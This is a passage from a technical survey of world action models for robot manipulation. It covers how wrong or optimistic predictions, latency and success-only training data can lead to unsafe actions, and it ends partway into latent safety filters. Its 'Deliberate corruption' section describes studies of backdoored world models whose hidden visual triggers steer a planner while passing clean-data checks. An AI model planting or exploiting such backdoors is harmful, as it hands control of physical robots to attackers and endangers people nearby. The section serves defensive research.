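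A longer search can also improve results. In Gao and colleagues' tests of DINO-WM on Push-T, CEM solved more problems the more plans it tried, which fits its adversarial rate of 0% in that setting. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) found that a longer search also helped gradient-based planning on Cube. When the number of iterations increased from 10 to 200, success with one model rose steadily from 66.3% to 79.1%. With another, it rose from 66.1% to 72.7%, with almost no gain after the first 30 iterations. Engineers should test the number of iterations for each model, as they would test the learning rate.

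Replanning is the strongest reason to think that adversarial plans matter less in practice. On Wall, CEM with replanning solved 88% of problems without the check and 89% with it. But the released settings for this test stop each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse, so early stopping also contributed to the 88%. On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

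More frequent replanning doesn't always help either. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), CEM's average success rate was 61.5% when the robot executed five blocks of actions before replanning. With the same planning budget, it fell to 40.5% when the robot replanned after every block.

The 88% on Wall includes problems the agent solved only on its second attempt. The first plan succeeded in 54% of cases without the check and 66% with it. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of a simulated wall loses only time, but the first plan's success rate matters more for a robot holding a full cup above a laptop.

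## Whether the predicted future matches the action

A planner such as CEM chooses a plan based on the future its model predicts. A WAM generates actions itself, and the predicted video may have little or no effect on them. Suppose an operator watches a predicted clip of a robot carrying a cup of water safely past a laptop. The clip may not have influenced the robot's next movement, and even if it did, the movement may not produce what the clip shows.

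### Fast-WAM

During training, learning to predict video can teach a robot's network how things move. At run time, the predicted video can give the robot a future to aim for. Most WAMs use prediction in both ways, so their success rates don't show which one matters. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026) separated the two effects.

Fast-WAM joins a video model with 5 billion parameters to a smaller network that generates actions. In training, the video model learns to predict future frames while the action network learns to imitate recorded actions. Both can use the current image, but a mask inside the network stops information from the future frames reaching the actions. Yuan and colleagues can therefore leave out the future frames at run time without removing any information the action network used in training. The video model processes the current image once and generates no video.

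The Fast-WAM paper compares its design with three variants built on the same video model. The first generates video and actions together, as DreamZero does. The second generates the video first and infers the actions from it, as UniPi does. The third is Fast-WAM trained without video prediction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | Learns to predict video | Generates video at run time | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
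|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Joint | Yes | Yes, with the actions | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first | Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Leaving out the video at run time changed success by at most 1.2 points, and sometimes improved it. Leaving it out of training lowered success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. The difference was larger when a physical robot folded towels, and the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The video-first version succeeded most often of the four, but it took 810 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the main value of video prediction may lie in training.

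Success rates on individual tasks sometimes differed much more than the averages. When the robot had to press a stapler in randomised scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded in 97% of trials, the joint version in 50% and the video-first version in 57%. When it had to move a can to a pot, Fast-WAM did worst, at 88%, compared with 99% for the joint version and 100% for the video-first version. Yuan and colleagues trained each version separately, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training, but equal averages don't prove that the versions behave the same way.

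The tests also resembled the training data. Even the randomised RoboTwin scenes were of a kind that made up most of the demonstrations.

### Evidence for generating the future

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared Fast-WAM with a video-first policy in less familiar conditions. Both policies used the same video model as Yuan and colleagues. They learned from DROID's recordings of real robots and were then tested on tasks in surroundings that the recordings did not include.

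| Test | Fast-WAM | Video first |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, changed conditions | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| DROID, three new tasks in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID, three new tasks on a physical robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In one of the physical tasks, the robot had to put three blocks into a bowl. Fast-WAM placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. It also handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or stopped trying to pick up the right object after a missed grasp.

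This is strong evidence that run-time prediction can matter, but the size of the gap on DROID may not be typical. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions and the task, the gap was only 3.1 points, or 7.1 points when Kapoor and colleagues trained the video and action parts together. π0.5, a VLA that predicts no video, succeeded in 65.0% of the simulated DROID trials, so part of Fast-WAM's failure may come from how it learns from DROID's varied recordings.

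Kapoor and colleagues' own model, iWAM, takes a middle course. A flow-matching video model turns random noise into a video in many small steps, and each noise vector leads to one particular future. They trained the model to cover this path in a single step, in both directions. Training the action network then works as follows:

1. The model converts the recorded future back into the noise vector that would generate it.
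2. It runs once from that noise vector towards the future.
3. The action network receives the model's internal features from this run and learns to output the recorded actions.

At run time there is no recorded future, so the system draws a random noise vector and starts at the second step. It succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials, close to the video-first policy's rate, with about a sixth of the latency. A variant with fewer steps for the actions reached 85.0% on the physical robot. The action network seems to need information about one particular future, but not a finished picture of it. As with Fast-WAM, a person therefore has no picture to check.

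Other results fall between these positions. *Trace-WAM* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on the household tasks of RoboCasa-GR1. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the joint version scored 54.8% and Fast-WAM 44.8%. With all of them, the scores were 78.3% and 74.6%. The paper's own policy beat both, with 63.6% and 80.3%. In training, it learns to predict video and how points in the scene move in three dimensions, but it predicts neither at run time. A richer training signal can apparently make up for not generating a future at run time, at least on familiar tasks.

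However, Tang and colleagues had found the opposite order on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points there is weak evidence either way. Their test with the reversed future is more informative. Reversing the future changed the actions by about 2% on RoboCasa-GR1 and by 13% to 14% under the changed conditions of LIBERO-Plus. This fits both Yuan's and Kapoor's results. A policy can do familiar tasks with little help from a predicted future, but it relies more on the prediction in new situations.

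### A displayed future may not be the reason for the action

Some models that normally skip video prediction at run time can still display it. *Motion Chain of Thought* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is also called PILOT but is not the planner of that name. It learns to predict future frames in training and switches this off when the robot acts, but an engineer can turn the decoder back on to see a predicted frame.

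That frame doesn't affect which action the robot chooses. The decoder generates it from the current image and the instruction, without receiving the chosen actions, so it shows how the task might continue rather than what this particular movement would do. For example, the frame could show a full cup standing upright on the shelf when the robot is about to jerk it, and the robot would still jerk the cup if the frame showed a spill.

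An operator who treats the picture as an explanation would be misled. But a prediction can be useful without influencing the action. For example, a separate simulator could receive the chosen actions and warn of the spill.

Engineers can check whether a robot's actions depend on the predicted video. If a mask blocks every path from the video to the actions, as in Fast-WAM, they can't. If there is a path, engineers can alter the predicted future while the policy runs and measure whether the actions change, as Tang and colleagues did. The video can look right and the robot can succeed even when the actions don't depend on the video.

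### Action-state consistency

When a prediction does come with an action, the next question is whether it comes true. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measure this with a score they call *action-state consistency*. The robot executes the predicted actions, and the score compares the predicted observation $\hat o_{t+\Delta}$ with the real one $o_{t+\Delta}$, which the camera records $\Delta$ steps later:

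$$c_t = \exp\left(-\alpha\, d(o_{t+\Delta}, \hat o_{t+\Delta})\right)$$

The distance $d$ is the mean squared error between the two latent states, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the error grows. A distance of 2 gives 0.82, and a distance of 10 gives 0.37. Ruan and colleagues use the score only to rank episodes or candidates, so its exact value matters little. It can be computed only after the robot has moved.

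They tested Cosmos Policy, a joint WAM, on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks for one robot arm. They tested LingBot-VA, a WAM that predicts the future first, on RoboTwin 2.0. Because some tasks are harder to predict than others, they compared each episode with the average for its own task.

Successful episodes tended to be more consistent than failed ones. Over all tasks, the two averages were 0.76 standard deviations apart for Cosmos Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. Ruan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict success from consistency alone. Its AUC was 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. (This is the AUROC used above for adversarial plans.)

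But these AUCs cover only tasks where successful episodes were more consistent on average. Leaving out the tasks where failures were more consistent makes the score look better than it is, because an engineer with a new task doesn't know in advance which kind it is. If the scores of successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, the differences over all tasks would correspond to AUCs of only about 0.70 and 0.76.

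The score also covers whole episodes, including the part after something has gone wrong, so it is better suited to diagnosing a failure than to warning of one. Some of the mismatches explain what happened. In one episode, the model predicted that a door was closed when it was open, and the robot got stuck. In others, it wrongly predicted a successful grasp, a clear path for the arm, or a stamp landing inside the edge of the paper.

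### Background collapse

On some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed episodes were more consistent than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues found a common pattern they call *background collapse*, in which the robot stalls and the predicted and real scenes both become almost static, which makes the prediction accurate.

Two invented cases show how this affects the score. In the first, the robot is moving the cup, and in the second it has stopped with the cup pressed against the edge of the shelf.

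| Case | Change in the real scene | Prediction error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cup | 10 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Stalled at the shelf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The stalled robot gets the higher score, although its model did no better than a copy of the current image would have. In the first case, the model correctly predicted most of a large change.

Ruan and colleagues measured the change in the scene as the distance between the latent states at times $t$ and $t + \Delta$. Consistency tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with a correlation of −0.47 for Cosmos Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. In the failed episodes of the misleading tasks, the change dropped sharply over time. In some of these episodes, the robot had stopped because the policy behaved as if the task were finished. In others, the object had left the camera's view.

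An engineer should therefore read the two numbers together and distrust a high consistency score when little has moved. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a robot may need to keep still, for example while water settles. Background collapse also occurred, though less often, on tasks where consistency was otherwise a good guide.

### Choosing among several futures

A WAM starts from random noise, so it can generate several candidates for the same situation, each with its own actions and predicted future. The robot can then execute the one that looks best. Ruan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among eight candidates.

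The first is to use *predicted value*. Cosmos Policy estimates how well the task will go from each predicted future, and the robot takes the candidate action with the highest estimate. This requires a model that predicts value, and the optimiser's curse applies to its estimates as it does to predicted costs.

*Consensus* needs no such estimate. It averages the predicted futures of all $N$ candidates and chooses the one closest to the average:

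$$\bar o_{t+\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat o^{(j)}_{t+\Delta}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, \exp\left(-\alpha\, d(\hat o^{(i)}_{t+\Delta}, \bar o_{t+\Delta})\right)$$

The assumption is that random errors cancel in the average, which should then be closer to the real future than most single predictions.

The last method executes every candidate from the same starting state, measures the actual consistency of each, then returns to that state and executes the most consistent one. This requires a simulator that can restore an earlier state, so Ruan and colleagues treat the method as an upper bound on what selection by consistency can achieve.

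| Selection | Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa | LingBot-VA on RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 66.6% | 90.2% |
| Predicted value | 67.4% | – |
| Consensus | 67.3% | 93.0% |
| Executing every candidate | 68.0% | – |

On RoboCasa, consensus did about as well as predicted value, but neither raised the success rate much. With 50 trials on each of 24 tasks, a gain of 0.7 points is about eight more successes in 1,200, which could easily be chance. Even executing every candidate added only 1.4 points. The gain on RoboTwin is larger, but with only ten trials per task, it amounts to about 14 more successes in 500, or roughly one and a half standard errors.

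Averaging the candidates' actions, with more weight on those near the consensus, lowered success to 64.9% on RoboCasa and 86.4% on RoboTwin. The average of several good movements can be a bad one, as in CEM.

Consensus can't correct an error that most candidates share. Suppose a model trained on few spills predicts eight futures, and seven show a dry laptop while the eighth shows water on the keyboard. The eighth may be the only realistic one, but consensus rejects it because it is far from the average. Rejecting it does little harm if its actions were the only dangerous ones. But if all eight movements are equally jerky, the robot has discarded its only prediction of a spill.

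Consensus also looks only at the futures. It never checks whether a candidate's actions would produce the future that comes with them.

### WISE

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, add that check in a method called WISE. It gives each candidate three scores between 0 and 1 and executes the one with the highest sum:

$$R = r^{\text{exec}} + r^{\text{cons}} + r^{\text{task}}$$

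The execution score $r^{\text{exec}}$ depends only on the actions and falls if they exceed the robot's limits or imply implausible speeds, accelerations or sudden changes in acceleration. Robometer, a separate model, provides the task score $r^{\text{task}}$ without considering the actions, by estimating from the last imagined frame how far the task has progressed.

The consistency score $r^{\text{cons}}$ connects the two. An inverse-dynamics model infers from the imagined video which actions the robot seems to be making, and WISE compares them with the proposed actions. If $L$ is the average difference, in standard deviations of the training actions, and $g$ is the fraction of steps on which both agree about whether the gripper is open or closed, then

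$$r^{\text{cons}} = \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-L} + \tfrac{1}{2} g$$

The round-trip check applies a similar idea to planners. A planner's model receives actions as input and predicts the future that follows, while a WAM generates both the actions and the future.

Ahmed and colleagues tested WISE with four candidates per decision. They ran NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge on ten tasks from the RoboLab benchmark and a version of DreamZero on LIBERO. One competing method, GeoBoN, checks whether a predicted future has consistent geometry across camera views.

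| Selection | Cosmos 3 Edge on RoboLab | DreamZero on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 6.0% | 75.1% |
| Consensus | 18.0% | 75.9% |
| GeoBoN | 20.0% | 77.3% |
| Robometer alone | 20.0% | 77.4% |
| WISE | 24.0% | 78.3% |

The fourfold gain on RoboLab was from 3 successes to 12, with 50 episodes per method, and is unlikely to be pure luck. The lead over Robometer and GeoBoN is only two episodes, which could be luck. The LIBERO results are more reliable because they come from 2,000 episodes per method, but the 0.9-point lead over Robometer there could also be chance. GeoBoN was better on one of the four groups of LIBERO tasks, and Robometer was better on another.

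Most of the benefit seems to come from judging progress. On RoboLab, WISE reached 10.0% with the execution score alone, 16.0% with the consistency score alone and 20.0% with the task score alone. Removing the task score would have changed nearly half of WISE's choices on each benchmark, while removing the consistency score would have changed 17% on RoboLab and 30% on LIBERO. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test pairs of scores, so it's unclear from their results how much the consistency score adds to the other two.

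Background collapse may help explain why the task score matters so much. A candidate in which the arm stays still has smooth actions and a video that matches them, so it can get full marks on the first two scores. Only the task score penalizes its lack of progress.

The extra checks are slow. With WISE, an average RoboLab episode took 51 minutes instead of 15, and the time on LIBERO rose from 7 to 25 seconds. A physical robot already carrying a cup can't wait that much longer for each decision.

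### Agreement with the imagined future and with reality

These methods all look for some kind of agreement, but they compare different things.

| Check | What it compares | Available before the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| Action-state consistency | The predicted future and the real one | No |
| Consensus | One predicted future and the average of several | Yes |
| Predicted value or progress | The predicted future and the task | Yes |
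| Consistency score in WISE | The proposed actions and the actions implied by the imagined video | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency score measures only whether a candidate's action and predicted future agree, and that whether the future comes true is separately uncertain. They suspect that candidates whose actions and futures disagree are the most likely to go wrong. That is plausible, but their experiments measure success rates and don't test it directly.

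One of the paper's own examples shows how a prediction can be wrong about an object the robot is handling. In the imagined video, a banana stays close to the gripper as the robot tries to grasp it, but in the actual run the banana moves away. An inverse-dynamics model infers how the arm moved, and the arm might move exactly as imagined even when the banana doesn't.

The same can happen with a cup of water. Suppose the shelf is 10 cm away, and the WAM generates two candidates that take the same time. Both videos show the cup reaching the shelf above a dry laptop. Both candidates score 1 for execution and 0.8 for progress, and keep the gripper closed. For simplicity, assume each chunk is a single movement, with a standard deviation of 4 cm in the training data.

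| Candidate | Proposed movement | Movement in the video | Consistency score | Total | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 10 cm | 1.00 | 2.80 | The cup arrives, but water spills on the laptop |
| B | 6 cm | 10 cm | 0.68 | 2.48 | The cup stops 4 cm short and the laptop stays dry |

WISE selects candidate A because its actions match its video perfectly. The video predicts the arm and the cup correctly but gets the water wrong, and that error doesn't affect the consistency score. Candidate B's actions don't match its video, but the error is harmless because the next camera image shows that the cup has stopped 4 cm short, and the robot can move it the rest of the way.

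Even a comparison with the real image might not reveal the mistake in A. The arm and the cup are where the video showed them, and the spilled water takes up few pixels, so action-state consistency could be high even though the laptop is ruined.

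## How a wrong prediction becomes an unsafe action

A wrong prediction does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous when a robot acts on it and the result is serious. The argument that this will sometimes happen has five premises:

1. The robot will meet situations that its training data did not cover, since nobody can record every cup, room and movement.
2. The model will not reliably signal its error in those situations, as *Biased Dreams* found when disagreement stayed low while the error grew.
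3. Choosing the best-looking future favours optimistic errors, so a search can end in an adversarial plan.
4. The robot acts before a new observation corrects the error.
5. The robot cannot undo some of the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot carries 10,000 cups of water past laptops. In 200 cases, the cup or the movement is unlike anything in the training data, and in 20 of those the model wrongly predicts that the water won't spill. If new camera images let the robot correct half of these errors in time, 10 spills remain. If half of those reach a keyboard, the robot ruins five laptops. A planner that favours optimistic errors would increase the 20 wrong predictions, and faster replanning would reduce the 10 that go uncorrected.

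### Acting on an old image

Most WAMs and VLAs output a chunk of actions at a time, and many robots execute much of a chunk before new images have any effect. In *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), the Motubrain team measured a median delay of 0.8 seconds from camera to motor, including network transmission and computation. Their two-armed robot received ten commands per second, and each chunk contained 24 actions, or 2.4 seconds of movement.

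If this robot executed every chunk in full before taking another image, an event just after one image could not affect its movements for 4 seconds. The robot would spend 0.8 seconds computing the first chunk, 2.4 seconds executing it and, after taking another image, 0.8 seconds computing the next. Robots can shorten this delay by computing the next chunk while they execute the current one, but they still can't respond to an image until 0.8 seconds after taking it. An arm that moves a cup at 50 cm per second travels 40 cm in that time. Water in an ordinary mug sloshes back and forth about three times a second, so it could do so twice before the arm responds to the first slosh.

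In one of the team's tests, the robot had to pick five objects off a moving conveyor belt. It scored 20 out of 100 when it waited for each new chunk of actions, and 96 with the best overlapping method, which trains the model to continue smoothly from actions the robot is already committed to. Each score averages only five trials, but the gap is large. But this method can make things worse when an obstacle suddenly appears, because the new chunk should then depart from the old one. The team acknowledges that none of its blending methods can handle such a change.

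Computing time is falling quickly. In *RealtimeWAM*, Lv, Du and colleagues (2026) found that Fast-WAM takes over 300 milliseconds per call on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. They trained a version that generates its actions in one step, takes 12.2 milliseconds and loses less than 1% in accuracy on average. *AHA-WAM* (2026) reports a reduction from 416 to 41 milliseconds through better software, and to 18 milliseconds with fewer denoising steps. For comparison, the VLA described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) takes 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

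Given these figures, slow computation is a much weaker reason to accept the fourth premise than it was a year ago. But the figures cover only the networks' computing time, whereas the Motubrain team's 0.8 seconds covers the whole path from camera to motor. AHA-WAM also runs its video model separately from its action updates, so a fast update can still use a prediction based on an older image.

A fast network doesn't help much if the robot still commits to a long chunk of actions. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in VLAs, which keep acting on an old observation while they compute new actions. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) uses a small latent world model to make corrections within a chunk. Increasing the number of predicted candidates from 5 to 20 added only about 1.2 milliseconds. Its developers had hoped for larger changes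 in behaviour, such as a new strategy for catching a moving object the robot had missed, but mostly saw small variations on the original movement. Corrections this small might level a tilting cup, but they probably wouldn't take it around the laptop instead of over it.

Whether a correction comes in time depends on how much warning the robot gets:

$$t_{\text{image}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{warning}}$$

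The terms on the left are the wait for the next image, the time to compute new actions from it and the time to stop the arm safely. The term on the right is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and when the robot can no longer prevent the harm. Suppose the camera can see the water rising half a second before it goes over the rim, the next image is at most 0.1 seconds away and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to slow down. With a computing delay of 0.8 seconds, the correction takes up to 1.1 seconds and comes too late. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, it takes up to 0.35 seconds and prevents the spill. If there is no visible sign beforehand, faster computing cannot prevent the spill.

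### What the camera doesn't show

Some quantities that determine whether a movement is safe are barely visible in an image. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, point out that a person reaching for a cup anticipates its weight and its resistance to grasping before touching it. A robot that sees only the outside of an opaque cup has to guess how heavy it is and how it will respond to being grasped.

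Friction is a good example. Two fingers that each press on a cup with force $N$ can hold it still only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ the mass of the cup and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A full cup with a mass of 0.5 kg weighs about 4.9 newtons. If the cup is dry and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and $\mu = 0.2$, each needs about 12.3 newtons. A grip of 8 newtons therefore holds the dry cup and drops the wet one, although the two may look almost the same on camera. The first visible sign of the error may be the cup slipping.

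A model can learn some of this indirectly, for example from how heavy and light cups move in its training videos. Force sensors in the fingers would also help, but only once the fingers touch the cup. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists calibrated uncertainty and reasoning about contact among the open problems.

People can also be hidden from view. If a child's hand is behind the laptop's raised screen, the camera image is the same as it would be without the hand. A well-calibrated model would assign some probability to a hand being there. A model that outputs a single future will probably show an empty table, because the space behind the screen was usually empty in training. The hand then becomes visible only when the arm is already close to it.

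### Results the robot can't undo

The fifth premise is plainly true of some results, but it doesn't apply to most mistakes. The size of a prediction error is also a poor guide to the harm it causes. A 4 cm error in the predicted position of a cup may not matter in the middle of a shelf, but at the edge of the shelf it will break the cup.

| What happens | Does the cup reach the shelf? | Harm | Can the robot repair it? |
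|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes beside the cup | Not yet | None | Yes |
| The cup stops 4 cm short | Not yet | None | Yes |
| The cup slips and breaks on the floor | No | Damage | No |
| The cup arrives after spilling on the laptop | Yes | Damage | No |
| The cup arrives after the arm has hit a hand | Yes | Injury | No |

Many tests record only whether a robot succeeded at its task, but a robot can cause serious harm and still succeed, or fail without harming anything. In the Motubrain team's microwave test, for example, the robot got 20 points for each of five steps, such as opening the door and placing a bowl of food inside. The published scoring rules deduct nothing for spilling the food, so the robot could get full marks even if it spilled all of it.

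### Models trained mostly on success

Training data can make a model's predictions optimistic, just as a search can. Most robot recordings show people completing a task, and developers often filter out the failures.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a simple reason why this can teach a model to ignore the action. Suppose each recording consists of a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and an outcome, and that people always act in the same way in the same situation, so $a_i = \pi(x_i)$. Take any model $f(x, a)$ that predicts the outcome, and define a second model that looks only at the situation:

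$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

On every recording, $h(x_i) = f(x_i, a_i)$, so the two models have the same training error. If everyone who carried a full cup carried it slowly, a model that always predicts a dry laptop fits the recordings as well as one that has learned the effect of jerking the cup. Training error on these recordings can't distinguish the two models, though a real network may still learn the effect of speed from other recordings.

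In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took successful actions and changed them in ways that should cause a failure, such as a weak grip, an early release or a tilted wrist. The models received the actions as either motor commands or a description in words, and generated a video of the result. The *failure preservation* score is the percentage of these cases in which the video shows a failure. The table gives this score for some of the 12 model configurations they tested, along with the percentage of tasks completed in the videos when the actions were normal.

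| Model | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, after further training on successes | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, after further training on successes | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Happy Horse | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.0 | 87.2 |

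Further training on successes made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at predicting normal actions but worse at predicting failures. The larger model was no better at predicting failures. Part of the smaller model's drop may have a harmless explanation, since a model that rarely shows a completed task will also rarely show a false success. Yang and colleagues also inferred from basic physics that the changed actions would fail.

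Xu and colleagues used the same kinds of change as MiraBench on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, but executed every changed sequence. The robot still succeeded in 1,196 of 1,680 cases. The changes may have differed in severity between the studies, but some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic could be correct.

Cosmos Policy estimates the chance of success on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues found that it gave the 484 sequences that failed an average value of 0.601, compared with 0.603 for the successful originals, so its estimates were almost no help in telling a good action from a bad one.

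They also tested a physical Franka arm that had to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. The world model, Ctrl-World, had been adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations. Of 71 action sequences that had failed on the arm, 65 led to a predicted image closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure exaggerates the problem. Three people judged the predicted videos for 15 other failures without knowing which model had made them, and they classified 8 as successes, while the distance measure classified 13 as successes. Mistaking about half of the failures for successes is still alarming for a planner that relies on such predictions.

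Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on 90 failed and 24 successful variations of the demonstrations, along with 31 unchanged ones. In two tests with 30 failing sequences in total, the model made 10 success-like predictions, compared with 27 by a model given the same amount of training on only the unchanged demonstrations. The three judges saw no false successes in the 15 videos they rated. These results are encouraging, but they come from one arm and ten held-out demonstrations.

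Other studies point in the same direction:

- *DreamTrue* compares the success rates that world models predict for robot policies with the real rates in a simulator. For its baseline, the fitted line is $0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the real rate. A policy that always failed would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time, mostly because the model imagined completed grasps after failed ones.
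- *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a world model for evaluating the policies of a surgical robot. When its developers trained it only on successes, it often imagined false ones. The bias in its estimated success rates was 0.325, compared with 0.140 when they added failures to the training data.
- *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that pretrained world models were barely better at predicting failed contact than a model that predicts no movement at all. Adding simulated cases in which the gripper closes without securing the object reduced the error in the object's predicted motion by 18.0% on such contacts.

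However, training on successes doesn't always have this effect. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows videos in which a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still predicts realistic failures, such as a gripper stopping short of its target. These are selected examples without an error rate, so they show that such a model can predict failures but not that it does so reliably.

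The obvious remedy for overly optimistic predictions is to train the model on more failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects them from disturbed simulations and from half-trained policies, whose mistakes are subtler. But a model can also become too pessimistic. On one group of tasks in the study by Xu and colleagues, the original model rated only 2.5% of failing sequences as likely successes, but it also rated 99.7% of successful ones as likely failures.

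Better predictions of failure have not yet led to better actions. In simulation, the repaired version of Cosmos Policy completed 96.6% of tasks, while a version given the same amount of ordinary training completed 96.8%. One form of the repair reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. A robot could plausibly take a bad action because its model falsely predicted success, but these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

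### Objections

Replanning probably corrects most errors, so harm should be rare. But a robot can receive a new image and still continue with its old plan. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) argues that WAMs cannot detect when the robot has drifted from the predicted future. It adds a component that compares actual and predicted outcomes and issues a corrective instruction, which reduced failures on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) describes a related problem in models that predict each step from earlier ones. A mistake stays in the history and affects later predictions, so the paper's method discards the unreliable part. Both methods react after something has gone wrong, so they can help a robot recover from a missed grasp but can't prevent a spill.

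The third premise fails for a WAM that generates a single candidate, because without a search nothing selects for optimistic errors. The rest of the argument still holds if the model is optimistic for another reason, such as its training data. The optimiser's curse also applies again whenever the robot chooses among several candidates by their predicted value.

Force limits and emergency stops reduce the harm whatever the model predicts, and they are most useful against injuries from the arm itself. An arm that moves slowly and can't push hard is much less dangerous to a hand behind a laptop. But it can still pour water on the keyboard, or hot tea on the hand. An emergency stop can even cause the spill. If an arm moving at 50 cm per second stops within 0.1 seconds, the deceleration $a$ is 5 m/s², and the water surface tilts by an angle $\theta$ with

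$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g} \approx 0.51$$

or about 27 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the water rises about 2 cm at the front, even without counting the extra height from sloshing. Engineers would need a gentler stop for a robot that carries liquids, and a gentler stop takes longer.

Finally, a policy without predictions may be no safer. Agia describes unfamiliar situations and compounding errors as problems for learned robot policies in general, and VLAs also act on old images. Liang and colleagues add that a policy that outputs only actions doesn't show the expected result, or why a similar action would be unsafe. A person or a safety filter can at least check a predicted future. This objection seems largely right. The five premises give a reason to distrust predicted futures, but they don't show that robots would be safer without them. The comparisons between WAMs and VLAs measure how often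 the robots succeed, so they don't show which type causes less harm.

### Failed tasks, damage and injuries

There is a lot of evidence, from several types of model, that wrong predictions make robots fail at tasks. Most of it comes from simulation, but some comes from physical robots, as with DreamZero.

There is much less evidence on damage. Few of these tests count broken objects or spills separately from failures, and simulated tests can't break real objects. The experiment with the real cup comes closest, but it tested whether the model could predict failures that the researchers caused on purpose, not whether the model's errors would lead a robot to cause them.

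The argument that wrong predictions can lead to injuries is based only on reasoning. None of the results above involves an injured person or a real accident that investigators traced to a predicted future. Such accidents could still have happened, since these are laboratory studies of performance and accident reports appear elsewhere. The studies also can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because they measure whether the robot completes its task. A 5% failure rate could consist entirely of harmless missed grasps, and a robot that succeeds 99% of the time could still hit someone's hand while completing a task.

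### Deliberate corruption

An attacker could also make a world model's predictions wrong on purpose. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave only when a particular visual trigger appears. Their attacker controls only the published world model, while the victim supplies the planner, the goals and clean data. The planner still chooses the attacker's action because the corrupted predictions make it look best. In the strongest settings, the backdoor controlled every step on which the trigger was present, and the model still passed the usual checks on clean data. These tests ran in simulation, without triggers photographed in the physical world. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) shows that recordings that look safe can also lead to an unsafe policy if a world model uses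 them to generate training data. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a robot may then store the corrupted results as ordinary experience. Riaño and colleagues tested defences that include further training on clean data and detectors that look for triggers while the robot runs. Moderate retraining left the triggered failure in place, and retraining strong enough to remove it also badly degraded normal performance. When a detector finds a trigger, the robot still needs a safe action to take instead.

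## Safety filters and robust planning in latent space

A safety filter has to detect danger and supply an action that avoids it. Engineers know how to build such filters for robots whose dynamics they can write down and whose unsafe states are simple to define, such as an arm touching a wall. No practical formula covers every state in which a cup is about to spill, but people can recognise a spill in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a filter inside a world model and trained it on labelled images of failures.

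### How a latent safety filter works

The filter starts with a failure classifier $l$, a small network that gives each latent state a score. Engineers label recorded images as safe or failed. Training then pushes the score above a margin $m$ for safe images and below $-m$ for failed ones, by minimising

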